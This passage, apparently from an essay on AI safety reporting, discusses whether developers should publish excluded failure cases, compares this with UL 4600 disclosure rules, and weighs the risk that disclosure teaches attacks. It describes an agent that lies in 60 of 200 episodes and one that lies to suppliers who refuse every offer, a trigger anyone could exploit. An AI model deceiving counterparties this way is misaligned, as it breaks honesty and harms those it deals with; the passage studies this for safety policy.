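Developers can also publish the failures they exclude. If the company left out threateners but disclosed the 60 lies in 200 episodes and its estimates of the threateners' share and the loss from each lie, any reader could include them and recalculate the expected loss. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts, and later how accurate they were, in the documents that accompany new models. UL 4600 requires much less disclosure. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer doesn't have to publish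 any technical information from its safety case. The assessment report states how far the developer met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains.

Publishing a failure can teach people the attack. For a complicated exploit, the company could describe the failure in general terms and show the transcripts only to reviewers. That won't work for the self-saboteur, because anyone who reads that the agent lies to suppliers who refuse every offer can carry out the attack. The company would have to repair the agent before publishing, or commit in advance to a date by which it will publish whether or not the repair has worked.
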